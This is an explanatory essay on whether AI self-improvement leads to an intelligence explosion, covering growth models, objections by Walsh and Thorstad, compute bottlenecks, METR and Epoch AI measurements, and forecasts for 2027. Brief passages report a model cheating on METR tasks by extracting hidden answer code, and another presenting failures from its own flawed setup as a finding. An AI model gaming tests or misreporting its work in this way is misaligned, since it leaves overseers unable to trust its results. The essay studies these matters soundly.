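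Davidson and Houlden's simulations give a probability of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make more than ten. Little of this progress comes from acceleration after the initial jump in speed. They assume that the AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast, and that this makes software progress 8 times as fast, give or take a factor of four. If software previously doubled every three months, it now doubles every 11 days. At their median settings, the doubling time then shrinks only to a little under 10 days before software nears its limits and progress slows. So in the first year, the size of the initial jump matters more than whether $r$ is slightly above or slightly below 1. Even in Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle, with $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling of one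 month, software improves about thirtyfold within a year.

These figures apply once AI can do the research alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) covers the present, when people and AI share the work. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimates that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The paper sets $r$ at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, the loop can keep going without more chips or people only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. That requires research productivity to rise by about 15 per cent per index point. The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Each doubling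 of efficiency therefore multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

This conclusion reverses if software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. In that case, $r$ is about 2, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already past it. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs have grown much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

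### Would a smarter AI be better at AI research?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against an explosion, which he calls the "singularity" and defines as runaway exponential growth in the intelligence of a machine that redesigns itself. He still expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, which is the singularity in the plain sense. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, answered all six arguments, although he had earlier made very similar ones himself.

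Walsh argues that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that an Intel 286 processor is too slow for live speech recognition but a faster one can manage it, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might play decent chess. Nobody can test the claim about the dog. Walsh's point works well against forecasts that extrapolate processor speed, like Kurzweil's. It is weaker against the research model, where AI takes over only once it can already do the research, because a competent researcher who thinks 30 times as fast gets more done.

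Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is just one level on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. Yampolskiy replies that human intelligence is special because a human with unlimited time and paper can compute anything that a universal computer can. This reply is weak, because every laptop is also a universal computer and none has set off an explosion. A better reply is that the threshold that matters is the ability to do AI research, which lies near human level because people do that research now. Walsh anticipated this and objected that it assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. That objection was fair in 2016, but the assumption can now be partly tested by measurement, because AI writes much of the code at AI companies.

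Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, and considers this "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. Deep learning produced excellent speech recognition, for example, but the speech recognisers did nothing to improve deep learning. Yampolskiy answers that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, though he concedes that this objection is probably the hardest to meet. Walsh's examples were all systems built for one task. Ord lists newer cases in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write code for its successors and ran experiments to improve AI systems. These cases show that AI already contributes to its own improvement, though not that the feedback is strong.

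### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

An AI could improve itself infinitely often and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the last, and the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy points out that some series grow without limit even though their terms shrink, such as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ Both are right, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether self-improvement has a limit. But Yampolskiy's series gives little support for an explosion, since it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach a total of 10.

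The philosopher David Thorstad developed this line of attack furthest in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis he rejects is that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it far surpasses people. He thinks so strong a claim about growth needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.
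- One slow part of a process can hold back all the others.
- Progress in hardware eventually runs into physical limits.
- Performance grows more slowly than what goes into it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

In the research model, Thorstad's example of Moore's law gives a ratio $r$ of about 5. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7 per cent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year. Ideas did become much harder to find, but if chips had been able to do the work of chip researchers, and nothing else had been in short supply, the feedback loop would have been strong enough to cause an explosion. Eth and Davidson give similar figures for computing hardware, 5 to 7, and warn that these may be too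 high because factories also improved through practice and scale. Thorstad is right that $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion only requires it to be smaller than $\lambda$.

The finding that performance improves linearly depends partly on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Walsh raises the same problem with scales of intelligence. Linear progress was still enough to take chess programs past every human player, so Thorstad's point counts much more against an explosion than against a singularity.

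Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is still justified. A long explosion requires $r$ to stay above 1 while software improves by many orders of magnitude, but the best measurement covers only ten years of image recognition. His point about slow parts holding back the rest is even more serious, because the ratios above come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

### Limits, and the fall of a famous hypothesis

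Software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Walsh says that machine intelligence will meet physical or other limits, which may not be far above human level. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much room is left. They put the computation in a person's first 30 years of learning at about $10^{24}$ operations, and guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will need $10^{28}$. On those figures, the brain would learn ten thousand times as efficiently as that AI. They expect gains beyond the brain's efficiency from better teaching material and from escaping the constraints of biology. Altogether they allow for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement, or at least a millionfold gain, though they describe much of this as guesswork.

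Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The time needed for some problems grows so quickly with their size that even exponential improvement in computers makes little difference, and no computer can solve undecidable problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of this field, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the hardness of other problems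 depended on the hypothesis and have lost their support. The refutation removes part of the barrier that Walsh described. It also counts against Yampolskiy's claim that, if P and NP differ, better solutions to such problems would come from more hardware and "not higher intelligence", because this improvement came from a better algorithm, which an AI found. The AI company Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and an internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm with no human input.

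Most of Walsh's argument still holds. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be useful. If the time grows as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for instance, a puzzle with 10,000 variables takes about $10^{30}$ steps. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Some problems, such as perfect play in chess on boards of any size, provably take exponential time, and no algorithm can solve undecidable problems. Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers or more exotic machines might avoid such limits, but quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems either, and nobody has found a fast quantum algorithm for 3-SAT.

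The part of the argument that still holds has little bearing on an explosion, because AI research rarely needs perfect solutions in the worst case. Finding the best possible settings for a neural network is intractable in general, yet engineers routinely train useful networks by settling for good ones. Walsh himself says that complexity theory is mostly about worst cases, though he adds that approximate methods have limits too.

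### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed the same.

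The effect depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more of one makes up for a lack of the other, as gas heating can replace electric heating. Complements are useful only together. A workshop with a thousand bicycle frames and ten wheels can build five bicycles, and more frames won't help.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the difference with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, the quantity that Nordhaus used for the whole economy. With equal weight on research computing power $K$ and labour $L$, research effort is

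$$R = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 and the chips stay the same. At $\sigma = 2$, where the inputs are substitutes, research effort rises about 30-fold. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the borderline case, the increase approaches tenfold. At $\sigma = 0.5$, where the inputs are complements, effort nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. Effort then stops growing while improvements keep getting harder to find, so the process dies out even if $\lambda$ is well above $\beta$.

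The evidence on $\sigma$ is poor. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power was inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden assume that it equals 1 and acknowledge that the assumption matters. They also cite interviews for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The AI researchers interviewed guessed that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by just 40 per cent, which makes computing power look less essential than the complements view suggests. But they were imagining today's teams with less computing power, whereas an explosion would mean hundreds of times more labour competing for the same chips.

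Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given size takes half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. They also expect AI researchers to waste less computing power by catching bugs in advance and stopping experiments once the result is clear. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

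The reply works if useful experiments stay the same size. The effective supply of experiments then grows in step with $S$, just as labour does, and the loop keeps its strength even when labour and experiments are complements. But if an experiment is informative only when its model is close to the current best, experiments grow in size as fast as software becomes more efficient, and the fixed stock of chips becomes a limit. Eth and Davidson recognise this possibility. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say which case is closer to the truth.

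Human labour can become the scarce input too. If AI did 95 per cent of research tasks instantly, people could spend all their hours on the other 5 per cent. Those tasks would get 20 times the attention they get now, so research could run at most about 20 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that gains in efficiency alone eventually stop helping, because they only provide more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do, while gains in capability reduce the number of tasks left to people. An explosion therefore needs AI to keep learning new kinds of research work, including the hardest to automate, and the simple equation assumes that it already has.

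Weston and Foerster (2025) go further in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, arguing that people and AI working together would reach superintelligence sooner than AI working alone because they are good at different things. The argument is plausible for today's systems, but it weakens as there are fewer things people do better than AI, and the paper doesn't measure how fast that is happening.

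Even AI that could do every task would have to divide the work among millions of copies and combine the results. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that this coordination could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. In the equation, $\lambda$ would fall as the workforce grew. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to coordinate better than people because copies of a program can share memories directly. Neither view has been tested at this scale, since no research team has ever had a million members.

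### The time it takes to train a new model

Training a new AI system can take months. In the worked example where the first doubling takes 3 months, the doubling time drops below one month after eight doublings, and a company that needs two months to train each model could not keep up with that pace.

Davidson and Houlden answer that some of the gains in software can be used to make training faster. In a variant of their simulation, the length of a training run has to halve every time the pace of progress doubles. At their median settings, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software, and halving the training time uses up one more. This constraint barely changes the results. The chance of three years' progress in one year is 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without it.

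Ord shows why this cannot continue indefinitely. He treats the loop as a series of generations, each of which takes time to build the next. The formula can reach infinity on a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. Generations that take 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into 2 years, but if they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no such date. There is also no such date if every generation takes at least some minimum time, even a day, however much each improves on the last. Some steps in AI research, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects the quick steps to stop yielding improvements soon unless the slow ones advance too.

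Ord thinks a plausible course is a period of acceleration while AI replaces people in the loop, then steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. The steady growth could still be extremely fast. If software doubled once a month, it would improve about four thousandfold in a year. A minimum training time would rule out only a runaway to infinity, which Ord doubts anyone in the field believes in.

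## How close is AI to exceeding human intellect at the end of 2026?

AI can improve itself without people only if it can already do the research, and a singularity in the ordinary sense requires machines to outdo people at much more than calculation. By December 2026, AI had settled mathematical questions that no one who tried had been able to answer, but that autumn the best models could not do the ordinary work of a small research group to the standard the group expects of its employees.

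### How METR times a task

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The AI then gets roughly the same instructions and tools and makes six attempts at each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

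METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is $h$, because $p(h) = \tfrac12$. At the 80 per cent horizon, $(t/h)^k = \tfrac14$. If $k = 1$, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of only 7 minutes. The 50 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to work where mistakes are expensive. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

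A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, and the AI usually finishes several times faster when it succeeds. Its chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's experts also start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would. The person whose work the AI would replace already knows it and might finish a 12-hour task much sooner.

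### From seven months to four

METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 104 to 158 days. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR first put it at 14.5 hours but lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

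Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

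The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

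### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails at enough tasks. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models were already close to passing everything in the enlarged test. In May METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach about 60 hours by December, nearly four times that limit. To measure a 60-hour horizon properly, METR would need many tasks that each take a paid expert a week or more.

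METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

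Cheating makes the long tasks even harder to score. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

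METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November, alongside a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more relevant to the comparison with human intellect than another doubling of the time horizon would be, because the time horizon only measures work on problems that someone has already chosen as worth solving.

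### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems are a harder test than any task METR can commission. A model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody has it, and it must outdo the work of a whole profession over many years. A model passed this test in October 2026 by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, fell in November 2026 to a proof made with AI. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is the sum

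$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis says that all its zeros, apart from an easily described set, have real part $\tfrac12$. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is wrong by at most about $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$, so roughly the first half of its digits are correct. Number theorists had already proved many results by assuming the hypothesis, and these results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

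OpenAI also announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory during the summer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

These results rule out the view that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are less useful for judging how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely announce the problems their models fail to solve. Mathematics also suits today's models unusually well. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so a model can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. A chemist who has to run an experiment to test each idea can't test ideas that quickly.

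### What AI does for OpenAI's researchers

AI companies also measure how well AI does their own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

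A success rate of 46 per cent on such tasks corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of a little under three hours. Eight months earlier, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The figures are not directly comparable, since they concern different models and OpenAI's tasks come from people who choose what to delegate. Part of the gap is probably because OpenAI researchers who know the code need less time than METR's contractors, but part is probably because real work is harder than a self-contained exercise with a clear goal. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

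The rate of improvement is closer to METR's. In the logistic curve above, the odds of success on a task of fixed length are $(h/t)^k$. Raising the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent increases the odds from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.9-fold. With $k = 1$, the horizon also rises 2.9-fold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. This is a rough calculation from two points, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, it suggests that gains on tests carry over to real research, though from a lower starting point.

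### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The success rate at single tasks doesn't determine how much faster the whole company works. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

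METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

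With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would mean that the acceleration at Anthropic is smaller than it looks. Outsiders have trouble checking this because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the internal models make this reading untenable.

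METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

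The reasoning behind the 80 per cent is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. METR had better access than any other outsider, but much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

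Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unpublished version of that report, however, the company put its central estimate just below a doubling and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

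A doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies that researchers' effective labour has more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that AI ability grows through better software and more training compute. If these contribute growth rates $s$ and $c$, and $c$ stays the same, doubling the total requires software progress to rise from $s$ to $2s + c$, which is $2 + c/s$ times as fast. She estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't speed up, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times.

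This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but both figures are uncertain. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 in her model, the first step would require only about 3 to 5 times as much labour. Even with a tenfold gain, AI could still depend on people. METR found that Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

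### Epoch AI tests its own work

Epoch AI gave models the work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held both to the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent of the items on the grading rubric. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

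In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A good researcher would have suspected the setup first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to learn from but crammed too much information into its graphic, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

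Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

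No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI runs the test. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once models master them, the test will always consist of tasks AI can't yet do. Averages are more informative, and the best average score rose from 65 to 82 per cent between the two rounds, though the rounds may not be comparable.

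Hong and colleagues use these results to explain why AI's economic effect lags behind its benchmark scores. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Someone also has to find and fix the faults in AI's work, so output that meets 65 per cent of a standard saves less than 65 per cent of the labour. If a job takes an employee four hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes three, the employer saves only a quarter of the time, however fast the AI is. The saving jumps once the output is reliable enough that nobody needs to check it. Economic effects can therefore lag for years and then arrive quickly, so the present lag is weak evidence that AI is far from human ability.

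### Which people, and at what work?

Sandberg's simple model of overtaking has one line for machines and one for people, but each kind of work needs its own pair of lines, which cross at different times. Even the leading models differ in their strengths. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI).

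On well-specified programming tasks that take hours, the best models now do at least as well as a skilled newcomer to the project, and are usually much faster. On some research problems in mathematics and computer science, AI has gone further than anyone in the field. Technology already exceeds human intellect in those senses, but not in choosing a research direction, designing a useful experiment or noticing that a surprising result is a mistake. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to beat the cleverest person at all intellectual work, and no current model comes close to that. By that standard, the singularity had not happened by December 2026, and Altman's statement that we are already in it is true only under a looser definition.

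AI research has not reached Cotra's parity either, the point at which losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. She estimates that AI makes software progress at Anthropic two to three times as fast, so losing the AI would cut that progress by half to two-thirds. Losing the people would probably cut it more, as long as AI can't handle the most important parts of training by itself.

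How far off the rest is depends mainly on whether skill at checkable problems turns into judgment. OpenAI's success rate on real research tasks doubled and Epoch AI's best score rose, which suggests that some of it does. But METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, so the process doesn't seem to be automatic. No test of judgment has yet run long enough to show a trend like the one for time horizons, so the fastest-improving measures of AI cover abilities where machines are already closest to people or ahead of them.

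## When do forecasters expect it, and how good have such forecasts been?

There is no long record of AI's research judgment to extrapolate from, so anyone who names a date has to guess how quickly that judgment will improve. Forecasters also give dates for different events. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that the same people usually hold: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. The singularity in the plain sense lies somewhere between the first and second claims. A forecaster can accept the first claim and reject the other two without contradiction.

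### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The most detailed case for an early date comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company with an SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

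TED-AI would be a singularity in the plain sense, but an SAR might not be, because it could excel at AI research and still be mediocre at law or history.

Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters want a pause, so they hope this assumption proves wrong. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If there were a one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028, a 50 per cent forecast that assumes no slowdown would fall to 40 per cent overall.

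### From a speedup to a date

The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and used several methods to estimate the date of SAR from recent trends.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
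| Extend the speedup that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

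The straight-line method relies relatively little on METR's private evidence, because it depends on how fast models have improved, not on how much of that improvement AI caused. It also assumes no further acceleration, which makes it conservative if the feedback loop is real. But it assumes that "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, will keep rising with benchmark scores, even though METR and Epoch AI both found that judgment lags behind those scores.

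The full model simulates AI progress many times with different assumptions, and it gives the earliest date because the forecasters discard every run that doesn't match METR's result. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speedup by November. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small, extreme group of runs in a model that the forecasters think went wrong somewhere. When they also required runs to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

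Discarding the other runs also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose a study like METR's would report such a speedup 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speedup a 4 per cent chance beforehand should raise that to 25 per cent, not 100. These error rates are invented, but METR itself called the share due to AI a guess.

The group's earlier method shows how much depends on a few uncertain inputs. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an easier milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI makes coding $u$ times as fast today, $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, and the milestone requires a speedup of $U$, the wait is

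$$d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right) \text{ months.}$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were $u = 2$, $d = 5$ and $U = 20$, which give 21 months, or May 2028. An Anthropic staff survey had put the current speedup at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study of developers had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. Using 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Disagreement about how useful AI is now therefore changes the forecast by more than a year and a half.

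The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that two other methods, one using revenue and one using METR's time horizon, gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledges that its members might have unconsciously picked values that supported their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### How far the forecasters moved

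| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
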